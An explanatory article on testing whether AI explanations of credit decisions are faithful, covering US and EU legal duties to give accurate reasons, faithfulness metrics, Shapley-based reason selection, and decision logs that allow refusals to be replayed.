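# Checking AI explanations with decision logs and challenger models

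## What an AI explanation claims and why it needs checking

Banks, insurers and employers use statistical models to help decide whom to accept, and they often have to tell the people they reject why. An explanation of an AI decision is an account of why the model returned its result. The explanation can be wrong even when the decision was sensible, and a wrong explanation can sound as plausible as a correct one.

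In an invented but ordinary case, a woman applies for a $12,000 car loan. The bank feeds a model five facts about her, called inputs: her income, her existing debts, her late payments over the past two years, how long she has lived at her address, and the age of the car. The model is a mathematical function, fitted to the records of past borrowers, that turns inputs into a score. Her score is an estimated 17% chance that she will default. The bank refuses anyone above its threshold of 12%, so it refuses her. Its letter lists two principal reasons, "delinquent credit obligations" and "length of residence".

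The deployed model is the one the bank uses for its real decisions. Its output is whatever it returns for a case, here either the 17% or the refusal that follows from it. The real-world outcome would be whether the applicant repaid, which nobody can know because the bank never lent her the money.

### Where reasons come from

If the bank used an old-fashioned points scorecard, its staff could read the reasons directly from the model, such as the points lost for late payments or a recent move. This is a built-in explanation, which comes from the model's own structure. Another example is the path an application takes through a decision tree. Many newer models have no structure that a person can read this way. For those, the bank needs a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method computes after the output. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring,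 2025) describes such methods as approximating a model's reasoning from its past inputs and outputs.

Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation describes the model's overall behaviour, for instance with a chart of how the average score changes with the age of the car. A local explanation describes a single output. A refused applicant needs a local explanation, because late payments may raise scores a great deal across all applicants and still have had very little effect on hers.

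Local explanations come in a few common forms. A feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to the output, say six percentage points for the car and one for the late payments. A counterfactual describes a change that would have altered the output ("with a newer car, the bank would have approved the loan"). A selected rationale lists the inputs that mattered, without numbers. Written reasons are sentences produced by a person, a template or a language model. One form is often made from another. For example, a bank can compute an attribution, keep the top few inputs and print them in a letter.

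Even a list of two factors is ambiguous. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that a selected rationale can mean that the output depends on the named inputs, or that the named inputs are enough to produce it. Suppose an applicant has both a recent bankruptcy and a very low income, and either alone would lead the bank to refuse the application. "Bankruptcy" is a correct reason if it means that the bankruptcy was enough for a refusal. It is wrong if it means that the refusal depended on the bankruptcy, since the bank would have refused anyway because of the low income. Anyone checking the reason has to settle which claim it makes before choosing a numerical test.

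### What it means for reasons to match

People may mean different things when they say an explanation matches the outcome well. The weakest meaning is that the reasons are consistent with the decision. For example, if a bank refuses a loan and its letter cites late payments, the reason fits the refusal because late payments count against a borrower. Anyone with the letter can check this much without seeing the model.

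An explanation can contradict the assessment it is meant to explain, as in a dispute that reached the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract worth €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria that had classed her as not creditworthy. But the information the company gave CK, including her score, showed very good credit standing. The Vienna court hearing her case saw clear signs that this information was contrary to the facts.

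A stronger kind of match is that the stated reasons are the factors that drove the output. Shanklin and colleagues define this property, faithfulness, as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. The car loan shows how a consistent explanation can fall short of it. Suppose an employee reruns the application with a spotless payment record and ten years at the same address. The score drops only from 17% to 15%, which is still a refusal, so the decision did not depend on the two factors in the letter. The employee then restores the late payments and the recent move, and swaps the fourteen-year-old car for a four-year-old one. The score drops to 9%, and the bank would have lent, so the two factors were not enough to cause the refusal either. The car made the difference, but the letter doesn't mention it.

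A reason can be true of the world without being faithful to how the model decided. The letter could be unfaithful even though she did pay late and people who pay late may default more often. Equally, "age of automobile" would be a faithful reason even if the bank had the wrong car on file, or if old cars had nothing to do with repayment and the model had learned a chance pattern in its training data. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by the researcher Camburu, who warns against confusing faithfulness with giving correct grounds for the task itself, which have nothing to do with how a model decides.

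A faithful explanation of a bad model should show the model's flaws, and much of its value comes from doing so. A developer looking for the cause of a mistaken prediction wants to know which irrelevant input the model relied on, and an unfaithful explanation leads the developer to fix the wrong thing.

### Convincing and faithful explanations

One strength of the letter's reasons is that they are believable, since a refused borrower expects to read about late payments. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call this quality plausibility, meaning how convincing an explanation is to people. They insist on distinguishing it from faithfulness, meaning how accurately the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. Their example is a program that learns to write explanations by imitating ones that people wrote. Its explanations will sound reasonable, but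 there is no guarantee that they describe the model's decision. They then imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge has no cue to distrust it.

Asking people to rate explanations will therefore not reveal which are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in evaluating faithfulness, because a person who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations improve people's decisions does not help either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions,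 although the highlights are unrelated to how the model worked.

The best case for post-hoc methods comes from Hatherley and colleagues, who accept that these methods only approximate a model but defend them as useful. They cite an experiment in which radiologists looked for lung lesions in chest X-rays with the help of an AI system and its saliency masks, which mark the influential parts of an image. The radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than the system alone. This is a decent reason to give radiologists the masks, but weak evidence that the masks are faithful. The refused borrower is also in a different position, having only the letter, while a radiologist can look at the X-ray again.

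The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Hatherley and colleagues quote, argues that post-hoc explanations are bound to be wrong, because a completely faithful explanation would equal the model and nobody would then need the model. This is a fair objection to any explanation that is claimed to be complete, but a letter that gives two reasons is not presented as complete. Jacovi and Goldberg take the more workable view that faithfulness comes in degrees, and that an explanation should be judged by whether it is faithful enough for its purpose. They apply the same standard to built-in explanations. Researchers once treated attention weights, the numbers that set how strongly a language model draws on each word, as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on this.

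*Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), found no agreed definition of "explainability" among financial authorities. US agencies define it as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs, which is closer to faithfulness. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority defines it as the extent to which people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms, which is closer to intelligibility.

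### The legal duty to give accurate reasons

For credit in the United States, the law requires explanations to be faithful. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, obliges lenders to give refused applicants the principal reasons. *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), requires those reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that refuses on the basis of a scoring system may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The model in the invented example did score late payments and length of residence, but the letter would still break this rule because the bank omitted the car. The interpretation uses "age of automobile" as its example of a reason that lenders must disclose even if applicants may not see how it relates to creditworthiness.

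The rule is otherwise loose. A lender need not describe how or why a factor counted, so it can write "length of residence" without adding "too short". The CFPB considers more than four reasons unlikely to help, and it doesn't require any particular method for choosing them. A lender may, for example, pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who barely passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants.

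These methods can disagree. Suppose a scorecard gives our applicant 14 points for payment history and 8 for residence. People who just passed average 16 and 13, so compared with them she falls short by two points on payment history and five on residence. All applicants average 24 and 14, so compared with them she falls short by ten points on payment history and six on residence. Either order is acceptable under the interpretation, so more than one list of reasons can meet the legal requirement to describe the scoring system.

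Shanklin and colleagues describe two purposes for the duty to give reasons. Lenders who must state their grounds are less likely to discriminate, and applicants who learn the grounds can correct errors or improve their position. Unfaithful reasons defeat both purposes. A lender could conceal a forbidden ground by stating a permitted one. The woman with the old car could pay every bill on time for two years, apply again with the same car, and be refused again.

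US guidance on how this duty applies to AI has changed recently, but the duty has not. In 2022 the CFPB issued a circular confirming that lenders using complex algorithms must still give accurate reasons. A second circular, from the CFPB (2023), addressed whether lenders using AI may rely on the checklist in the bureau's sample forms when the listed reasons do not accurately reflect the real ones. The bureau withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with many unrelated documents, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). It explained in general terms that it now wanted guidance only where necessary and where it reduced the burden of compliance, and that it was cutting back its own enforcement. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". Such guidance is generally non-binding, so Regulation B and its official interpretation remained in force.

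A larger change came in April 2026, when the CFPB issued *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule that took effect in July. It removed liability for disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral-looking policy harms a protected group more than others. It also amended the provisions on discouraging applicants and on special-purpose credit programmes. The rule did not address refusal notices, which the bureau's overview of the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, still lists among the topics covered. The change arguably makes faithful reasons more important. Discrimination claims under the Act now depend on whether a lender treated someone differently because of a protected characteristic, and deciding that requires knowing the actual grounds of the decision.

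European data protection law leads to a similar result. In CK's case, the Court of Justice of the European Union held on 27 February 2025 that the General Data Protection Regulation gives people subject to automated decisions a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is sufficiently concise and intelligible. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

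The Vienna court had warned that if people cannot verify what a company tells them, the company can give them incorrect information, and the right is useless. An expert appointed by that court proposed that Dun & Bradstreet disclose CK's data, the formula, and the value it had assigned to her on each factor. The company would also list the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify what it disclosed.

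The expert wanted a record and something to compare it with. A decision log records the inputs, model version, steps, output and stated reasons for one decision at the time it is made. It is detailed enough for an examiner to run the decision again and test the reasons. A challenger model is a second model that an examiner compares with the deployed one to see where the two agree and whether the stated reasons hold up.

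## How faithfulness is turned into a test

The bank employee who reran the car loan application was testing the letter informally. Researchers have turned such reruns into formulas that score an explanation with a single number. The same explanation sometimes scores well on one formula and badly on another, so anyone who relies on a score needs to know what its formula measures.

### What a test has to specify

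Shanklin and colleagues break tests of faithfulness down into three choices. The tester decides what the explanation claims about the model, which altered versions of the case to run for comparison, and how to combine the results into one grade. In symbols, the faithfulness of an explanation e is:

Faith(e) = A[ℓ(ω)], with each comparison ω drawn from ν

Here ν is the method for producing comparisons. The rule ℓ scores whether the model's response to each comparison supports or contradicts the explanation's claim, and A combines the scores, usually by averaging. In the employee's first rerun, the claim was that the refusal depended on late payments and length of residence. The only comparison was the same application with good values in those two fields, so there was nothing to combine.

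Tests of this form use only the scores that the model returns for the original and altered cases. The tester must be able to run the model but does not need to see inside it. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published measures in this form and sorted them into three families. Some measures treat attributions as forecasts of how the score will change and compare them with the actual changes. Others disturb the inputs named in the explanation and test whether the score changes a lot. The rest keep the named inputs, disturb or remove everything else, and test whether the score stays about the same.

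Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, treats attributions as forecasts:

Infidelity = average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

In this formula, s(x) is the model's score for the original inputs x, and a higher score means stronger support for the output being explained. The tester subtracts a change I from the inputs and runs the model again. The square brackets hold the actual drop in the score. The attributions are φ, and the predicted drop is φ·I, the sum of each attribution times the change in its input. Infidelity is the average squared gap between the predicted and actual drops, so lower is better.

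The other two formulas come from DeYoung and colleagues (2020), who designed them for text. They grade a selected rationale R:

Sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

Sufficiency is the drop in the score when the model gets only the named inputs. A low value is good because it means those inputs nearly produce the output by themselves. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the model gets everything except the named inputs, and a high value is good because it means the output depended on them. In the car loan example, the two reasons in the letter have a comprehensiveness of 2 percentage points, because correcting them lowered the score only from 17% to 15%. The car has a comprehensiveness of 8 percentage points, because a newer one lowered the score from 17% to 9%.

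Removing an input is simple in text, where the tester can delete a word. But a loan application always has an income, so the tester has to substitute another value, and the grade depends on the value chosen. Substitution can also create applicants unlike any in the training data, such as someone with no credit cards and a high card balance. The model's response to such an applicant may reveal little about how it treats real applicants.

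### How two tests can disagree

Shanklin and colleagues prove with one small model that these three measures can contradict each other. The model has four inputs, which we can think of as warning signs A, B, C and D on a loan application. With all four present, the score for refusal is 20. Three competing explanations each name two of the signs:

| Signs named | Score with only these two | Score with only the other two | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
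|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 6 | 19 | 14 |
| B and C | 7 | 5 | 13 | 15 |
| C and D | 6 | 1 | 14 | 19 |

"B and C" is a better explanation than "C and D" by sufficiency, because the score is 7 with only B and C, but 6 with only C and D. "C and D" is better by comprehensiveness, because removing C and D lowers the score further, to 1.

Infidelity leads to a third pair, A and B, which is the worst of the three by both of the other measures. If the tester removes one sign at a time, the score drops by 12 for A, 3 for B, 2 for C and 1 for D. An attribution with exactly those four numbers has an infidelity of zero, the best possible value, and ranks A and B highest. Sign A matters a great deal when the other three are present, but A and B by themselves produce almost no score. The model behaves reasonably, in that adding a warning sign never lowers its score.

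Shanklin and colleagues conclude that each measure tests a different claim, rather than measuring the same quantity imperfectly, and that the explanation's use has to determine which claim matters. This seems right, but a company that picks its measure after seeing the results can pick the one that makes its explanations look best. An auditor should therefore want the company to justify its choice in advance.

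Another approach compares the case with other real cases instead of altered copies. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) defines two such measures. Consistency is the probability that another case with the same explanation gets the same output. Confusingly, the second measure is also called sufficiency. It is the probability that another case to which the explanation applies gets the same output, whether or not it received that explanation. In the car loan example, if the bank refused only 60% of applicants with late payments and a recent move, the letter has a sufficiency of 0.6.

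Both measures depend on who applies. Dasgupta and colleagues give the example of an animal recogniser whose explanations ignore marsupials, which may be fine in North America but not in Australia. A bank that tested its explanations on last year's applicants may therefore have to retest them when it enters a new market.

### Shapley values and the reasons in a refusal letter

Many attribution tools rely on Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players. Here the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the score for the case and the score for some reference case. The calculation starts from the reference case and switches the inputs to the applicant's values one at a time, noting how much each switch changes the score. The order of the switches can matter, so an input's Shapley value is its average effect over all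 possible orders:

φᵢ = sum over S of [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

There are m inputs, and S runs over every group of inputs without input i. The term v(S) is the score when the inputs in S are switched to the applicant's values. The fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

*Can I Trust the Explainer?* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the method with an imaginary model that rates film reviews. Leaving aside a rule for "very good", the model returns 0.7 if a review contains "nice", 0.6 if it contains "good" but not "nice", and 0 if it contains neither. A review with both words gets 0.7. If "nice" is counted first, it adds 0.7 and "good" adds nothing. If "good" is counted first, it adds 0.6 and "nice" adds the remaining 0.1. Averaged over the two orders, "nice" contributes 0.4 and "good" contributes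 0.3.

On this review, the model returned 0.7 because of "nice" alone. Shapley values also give "good" credit for the effect it would have had if "nice" had been missing. They therefore describe the model's behaviour across altered versions of the review, which may not be what a reader expects from an explanation of one output.

The values always add up to the difference between the two scores. Dasgupta and colleagues use this to prove that SHAP, a popular family of methods based on Shapley values, is perfectly consistent, meaning that two cases with identical attributions must have the same output. This is a weak guarantee, since any numbers that add up to the right total would pass the same test.

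Nair and colleagues at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values to choose the reasons in refusal letters, and the bank later filed a patent application for the procedure. As Shanklin and colleagues describe it, the lender first groups related inputs, such as several measures of credit history, into factors that an applicant would understand. It then divides the difference between the applicant and an approved reference applicant among the factors, and names those with the largest shares.

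The procedure measures that difference in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of default to the chance of repayment. A 17% risk of default corresponds to log-odds of about −1.6, and a 50% risk to zero.

The lender also has to choose the reference applicant. Nair and colleagues discuss several options, and their illustration uses an applicant at the favourable 75th percentile on every input. Shanklin and colleagues prefer someone close to the approval threshold. The letter is supposed to explain why the bank refused the applicant, and comparing her with an outstanding borrower could draw attention to shortcomings that would not have stopped her getting the loan.

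Factors that work together are harder to handle. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant with four weaknesses. A short credit history and high utilisation (using most of one's available credit) add 4 to the log-odds, but only when they occur together. Delinquency (missed payments) adds 3 by itself, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The applicant's log-odds are therefore 9.5 above the reference.

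In half of the possible orders, history switches before utilisation, so history adds nothing and utilisation adds the full 4. The reverse happens in the other half, so each gets a Shapley value of 2.

| Factor | Shapley value | Drop in log-odds if corrected alone |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |

A letter with two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries. But if only one factor were corrected, history or utilisation would help most, because fixing either one removes the whole 4. The most helpful pair would be delinquency and one of those two, which together remove 7, while correcting both factors in the letter removes only 5.5.

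The choice of factors in the letter could decide whether she gets the loan. Suppose the bank refuses anyone with a default risk above 12%. The reference applicant has a log-odds of −5, a risk of about 0.7%, and our applicant has a log-odds of 4.5, a risk of about 99%. If she corrects the two factors in the letter, her risk falls to 27% and the bank refuses her again, whereas correcting delinquency and utilisation lowers it to 8% and the bank lends. If the utilisation figure was a clerical error, the letter gives her no reason to check it.

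Lenders can also mislead applicants if they rank factors by how much each correction would help. Suppose the model adds the 4 points if *either* history or utilisation is bad, and an applicant has both problems. Correcting only one achieves nothing, because the other still triggers the penalty. The ranking would therefore give both factors zero and leave a large penalty out of the letter. Shapley values would again be 2 and 2, although the applicant now has to fix both factors, whereas fixing either one was enough before.

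The formulas for rationales also don't identify a single best pair of features. In the original example, the Shapley letter has the best sufficiency of any pair, since delinquency and inquiries alone account for 5.5 of the 9.5 points. It doesn't have the best comprehensiveness, because removing delinquency and utilisation lowers the score more.

US rules on refusal letters don't define how to divide a joint effect. Shanklin and colleagues see a good argument for Shapley values in that they avoid counting the same 4 points twice. The opposing argument is that a letter should help applicants find errors and improve their position. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender using the Shapley ranking still has to explain why the largest shares are the principal reasons. A lender could reasonably add a note that two factors acted together, which would be more useful to the applicant than either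 ranking.

### Models with known answers

All these measures score an explanation by how the model responds to comparisons, because nobody knows the true reasons of a complex model. Some researchers have instead built models whose true reasons are partly known, so that they can mark an explanation right or wrong. The best-known early example is a 2019 experiment by Camburu and colleagues. Its error rates are out of date because they describe the tools and default settings of that time, but its design is still instructive.

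Camburu and colleagues used a two-part model that predicts the ratings in beer reviews. The first part selects some of the words in a review, and the second predicts the rating from those words alone. The unselected words can still affect the prediction, because the selection itself can carry information. For example, given "very good", the first part might select only "very", to signal to the second part that "good" was there too. The researchers call this a handshake.

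To rule it out, they fed the selected words back into the model as if they were a whole review, and kept only the reviews for which the model selected the same words again. In those reviews, deleting all the other words leaves the rating unchanged. They also required at least one clearly relevant word, meaning a selected word whose removal moved the rating by at least 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A tool that ranks an unselected word above a clearly relevant one has definitely made a mistake.

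They tested three tools. LIME fits a simple linear model to the deployed model's outputs on altered copies of the case. SHAP estimates Shapley values. L2X looks for a fixed number of words that carry the most information about the output. The ranges below cover three separately trained models, which rated appearance, aroma and palate:

| Tool | Top-ranked word contributed nothing | At least one definite mistake in the ranking |
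|---|---|---|
| LIME | 2.9–14.8% of reviews | 13.9–32.1% |
| SHAP | 2.7–4.7% | 9.2–16.8% |
| L2X | 6.6–13.0% | 28.9–31.6% |

In one review, the only clearly relevant word was "gorgeous". L2X ranked "taste", "great", "mouthfeel" and "lacing" highest and left "gorgeous" out of its top thirteen. Camburu and colleagues remark that human judges who assumed the model was sensible might well have accepted this explanation, but the test could show that it was wrong.

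The error rates may understate the problem, because the test counts only mistakes that Camburu and colleagues could prove. They may also overstate the errors of LIME and SHAP, which average over altered reviews and can legitimately give weight to a word that the model would have used in other circumstances. That objection doesn't apply to L2X, which aims to find the words behind this particular output, yet L2X did worse than SHAP throughout. Camburu and colleagues suspect that this is because L2X's user has to specify in advance how many words matter.

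In a later test, described in *An Interpretable Loan Credit Evaluation Method Based on Rule Representation Learner*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network on 100,000 loan records from the lender Lending Club. The network converts exactly into a set of weighted rules, so they could see which rules had led to a prediction of default. They then treated the network as a black box and applied Anchors, a tool that explains an output with a short list of conditions. For one applicant, Anchors cited a loan amount of at least 9.5 (in the units of the processed data). The rules that the applicant had triggered contained no such condition, and Chen and colleagues concluded that the explanation was wrong.

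I would not put much weight on this example.

It is a single case, with no error rate. The loan amount was also one of the model's inputs, and one of the model's published rules favours certain applicants with amounts below 9.2. A larger loan could have counted against the applicant by keeping that rule from applying, and a check of only the triggered rules would miss this.

Chen and colleagues were also testing a different claim from the claim in an Anchors explanation, which is that other cases meeting the same conditions would nearly always get the same output. Dasgupta and colleagues show that precision, the usual measure of an Anchors explanation's quality, is identical to their version of sufficiency. Such an explanation can be correct even if the model reached its output in a different way, but it would still mislead an applicant who took it as advice and asked for a smaller loan.

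*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2026) summarises proofs that Shapley values, LIME, counterfactual explanations and several other methods give non-zero importance to suppressors. A suppressor is an input that has no statistical link to what the model predicts and helps the model only by cancelling noise in another input. Suppose a bank's income figures are too high every December because of bonuses. The month of application is unrelated to default, but a good model would use it to correct the income figure.

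An attribution that gives weight to the month is still faithful, because the model uses the month. These results are therefore a reason not to read attributions as facts about borrowers, but they are weaker evidence that the methods misdescribe models.

### Explanation tools on real credit data

Lenders need to know how such tools perform on models like their own, for which no one knows the correct explanations. The non-profit FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford tested tools from seven technology companies and several open-source ones in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023). All the companies explained the same four credit models: a logistic regression, a small neural network, and two complex models that each used 652 inputs. Four of the companies also supplied models of their own.

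The data came from one of the three main US credit bureaus and covered people who applied for a credit card between November 2011 and May 2012. The researchers trained the models on about 313,000 records and tested them on about 338,000. The models predicted whether a person would have a serious card delinquency, a card write-off or a bankruptcy within two years. About 15% of the people in the test data whose outcome was known had at least one of these.

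Blattner and colleagues had no known answers to check against, so they compared the inputs each tool chose with two benchmarks, inputs picked at random and inputs closely correlated with the chosen ones. If a tool has found what drove a refusal, improving the inputs it chose should lower the predicted risk more than improving the benchmark inputs. This tests dependence, as comprehensiveness does. They also checked whether applicants who resembled the refused person on the chosen inputs were likely to be refused too, which is closer to sufficiency in Dasgupta and colleagues' sense.

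Some tools passed both tests, even on the complex models. Others did no better than the correlated inputs, or even the random ones. The gap between the best and worst tools was wider for the complex models, and no tool was best at every task. A lender therefore can't assume that a commercial tool works, but it can run the random benchmark itself to expose a bad one with little effort.

The study could rank tools against each other and against the benchmarks, but it could not confirm that any tool had found the most important inputs. The bureau also required the researchers to hide the names of some inputs, so they could not test the last step, in which a lender turns inputs into the reasons printed in a letter. A letter could therefore be misleading even if the tool behind it passed every test in the study.

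The tools that did well mostly agreed with each other once the researchers grouped correlated inputs into families such as "mortgage delinquency". Without this grouping, a complex model may treat mortgage payments that are 30, 60 and 90 days late as three separate inputs, and two good tools may pick different ones.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) helps explain why grouping is necessary. It gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose two models predict equally well, but one relies more on 30-day lateness and the other on 60-day lateness. A ranking that puts one input above the other and stays the same for both models must be wrong about one of the models. A lender can avoid the problem by treating the two inputs as a single factor, as the Wells Fargo procedure does with related inputs.

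Even a good list of drivers may not show a lender what to change. Blattner and colleagues looked at recommendations to make a model fairer by dropping the few inputs that contributed most to racial disparities. Dropping them did not significantly improve fairness, and it made the predictions significantly worse. Automated searches for fairer models worked much better.

### What attributions cannot reveal

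*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a theorem that gives reason to be careful about drawing such conclusions from attributions. The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a reference output. It is linear if its attributions for the sum of two models are the sums of its attributions for each model. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a common method for neural networks.

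The theorem also assumes that the model comes from a moderately rich class, a condition that neural networks easily meet. Under these assumptions, someone who uses the attributions to infer how the model behaves around a case can, in the worst case, do no better than random guessing. Attributions alone therefore cannot guarantee a correct answer, though they may still be informative about many actual models.

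For example, suppose a model predicts default risk from credit utilisation alone. An applicant uses 80% of her available credit and has a predicted risk of 20%, while the reference applicant uses 30% and has a risk of 10%. A complete method must attribute 10 percentage points to utilisation, whatever the model does between those two values. In one model, the risk might climb steadily, so that cutting utilisation to 75% lowers it to 19%. In another, the risk might peak at 25% when utilisation is 75%, so the same cut raises it. The attribution is the same for both models, even though advice to make that cut would help the applicant only under the first.

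The theorem covers only broad questions about flexible models, and Bilodeau and colleagues point out several narrower exceptions. If the model is linear, it behaves the same way near the case being explained as it does everywhere else, so attributions are enough to recover its behaviour. For very small changes to an input, the model's slope at that point is enough to tell how the output will change.

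The most useful exception for a lender is to test a specific change by running the model. To find out what would happen at 75% utilisation, the lender can enter 75% and read the score instead of inferring the effect from an attribution. For a past decision, this means replaying the case, which requires the original inputs and the version of the model that scored them.

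## Decision logs: what they record and what can be checked from them

A decision log should have one entry for each decision, with everything needed to replay it. Piernot reports in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that companies using an outside AI service often log the inputs and outputs but leave out the model version, the prompt, the thresholds and any later processing that shaped the result.

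### What one entry has to hold

For the refused car loan, a complete entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry for the car loan | Problem if the field is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 March 2026, 10:42 | Nobody knows which data and rules applied |
| Raw inputs | Income, debts, two late payments, date of last move, car built in 2012 | Errors in the transformed inputs stay hidden |
| Transformed inputs | The same facts as numbers, such as a car age of 14 years | The examiner has to guess what the model received |
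| Model and code versions | Credit model 4.2, data-preparation code 1.9 | A replay may run the wrong model |
| Random seed | None, because the model involves no chance | A model that involves chance may return a different score |
| Output | 17% risk of default | There is nothing to compare a replay with |
| Threshold | Refuse above 12% | The score does not account for the refusal |
| Human override | None | A person's decision may look like the model's |
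| Reasons issued | "Delinquent credit obligations", "length of residence" | There is no explanation to test |

The random seed is the number from which a computer generates its random choices, so the same seed should produce the same choices again.

The bank needs both sets of inputs because the model receives only the car's age, which a separate program works out from the year of manufacture. Suppose that program had a bug that added ten years to every car's age. Replaying the decision from the transformed inputs would return the same 17%, so the bank wouldn't notice the bug, but comparing those inputs with the raw ones would expose it.

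A version number is useful only if the bank has also kept that version of the model. In *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, Han (2026) recommends storing a working copy of the model along with the thresholds, the randomness settings and the exact responses from outside software. Some lenders now use AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in steps and call other software. For these, Han also recommends keeping the messages that agents send each other.

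A company can find out whether its log is good enough before anyone attempts a replay. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) describes a program that checks each logged decision for six things:

- the exact model version
- the full context of the decision, including the agent's memory and tools
- the randomness settings, or known limits on how much the output varies
- what any monitoring system could observe
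- the permissions and policies in force
- enough detail about the surroundings to re-create the moment of decision

The program rates whether each decision can be replayed, as possible, degraded or impossible, and lists what is missing. A bank would benefit from running such a check when it first deploys a model, because it may be unable to recover the missing details by the time a customer complains.

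Some questions cannot be answered from any single entry. The entry for the car loan gives the threshold as 12%, but not the bank's reasons for choosing it. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) summarises work by Cobbe, Lee and Singh on "reviewability", which covers what a company should record at every stage, from commissioning a system and building the model to making decisions and investigating them.

### What happened, how to repeat it and what caused it

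A log may record a decision without allowing anyone to rerun it. Suppose the bank fills in every row of the table but deletes the old model after each update. It can still prove that it scored the applicant at 17% on 3 March, and that 17% was above the threshold. But it can no longer find out whether a newer car would have changed the score.

A log may also allow an exact replay without showing what caused the output. The same model with the same inputs will return 17% again, whether the score was due to the car, the late payments or a bug. To learn about causes, the examiner has to change something and rerun the model.

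Even that can mislead with an AI agent, as *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) shows with a small artificial example. The agent takes four steps, which we can think of as a greeting, a record search, a formatting step and a recommendation. The search is equally likely to return a favourable or an unfavourable record, and the recommendation agrees with the record nine times out of ten. The final score is the average of the record and the recommendation, counting favourable as 1 and unfavourable as 0. The greeting and the formatting do not affect the score.

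In one run, the record and the recommendation are both favourable, so the score is 1. An examiner then redoes one step with a fresh random choice and lets the agent continue from there. If the later steps also make fresh random choices, redoing the record search lowers the score by 0.5 on average. Redoing the greeting lowers it by the same amount, because the agent then repeats its search and may get a different record. The examiner therefore cannot tell from the scores that the search was decisive and the greeting irrelevant.

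This problem disappears if the log holds the original random draws and the examiner reuses them. Redoing the greeting then changes nothing, while redoing the search still lowers the score by 0.5. However, in about one run in ten, the recommendation is the opposite of the record. If the examiner changes the record in such a run, the recommendation also flips, so the two effects cancel out and the score stays at 0.5. The search then appears irrelevant, although it influenced both halves of the score. Mahale proves this only for the artificial agent and does not know how often it happens in real ones.

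### Replaying the refused loan

With an ordinary credit model, an examiner can learn a lot from three runs. The first should rerun the logged entry unchanged. If the score is 17% again, the log contains the right model and inputs. If it is 14%, something in the log is missing or wrong, and the examiner has to find the cause before continuing, because any further tests would be of a different decision.

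Next, the examiner corrects the two factors named in the letter, as the bank employee did. The employee's correction lowered the score from 17% to 15%, so the factors affected the score but the refusal did not depend on them. A fall to 11% would have shown that the refusal did depend on them. If the score had stayed at 17%, the examiner would have found no sign that the model used either factor and would have had serious reason to doubt the letter.

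Finally, the examiner restores those inputs and changes one that the letter did not name. When the employee reran the model with a newer car, the score fell to 9%, which showed that the letter had left out an input that affected the score. A company checking its own letters could easily skip this run, because nothing in the letter suggests it. The examiner should try every unnamed input, which is quick for a model with five inputs. For the models with 652 inputs in the FinRegLab study, changing related inputs as a group would be more practical.

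Han ran such a replay on real home-equity credit line data published by the credit-scoring company FICO. Han fitted one model to 5,808 records and a refreshed version to 7,745, using the same five inputs. Both versions approved applicants with a risk score below 0.45, denied those at 0.55 or above, and referred everyone in between. For case 2270, the original model returned 0.5580 and denied the application, while the refreshed model returned 0.5488 and referred it. A lender that had kept only the refreshed model could not have reproduced the denial, and any explanation from that model would have been for a referral.

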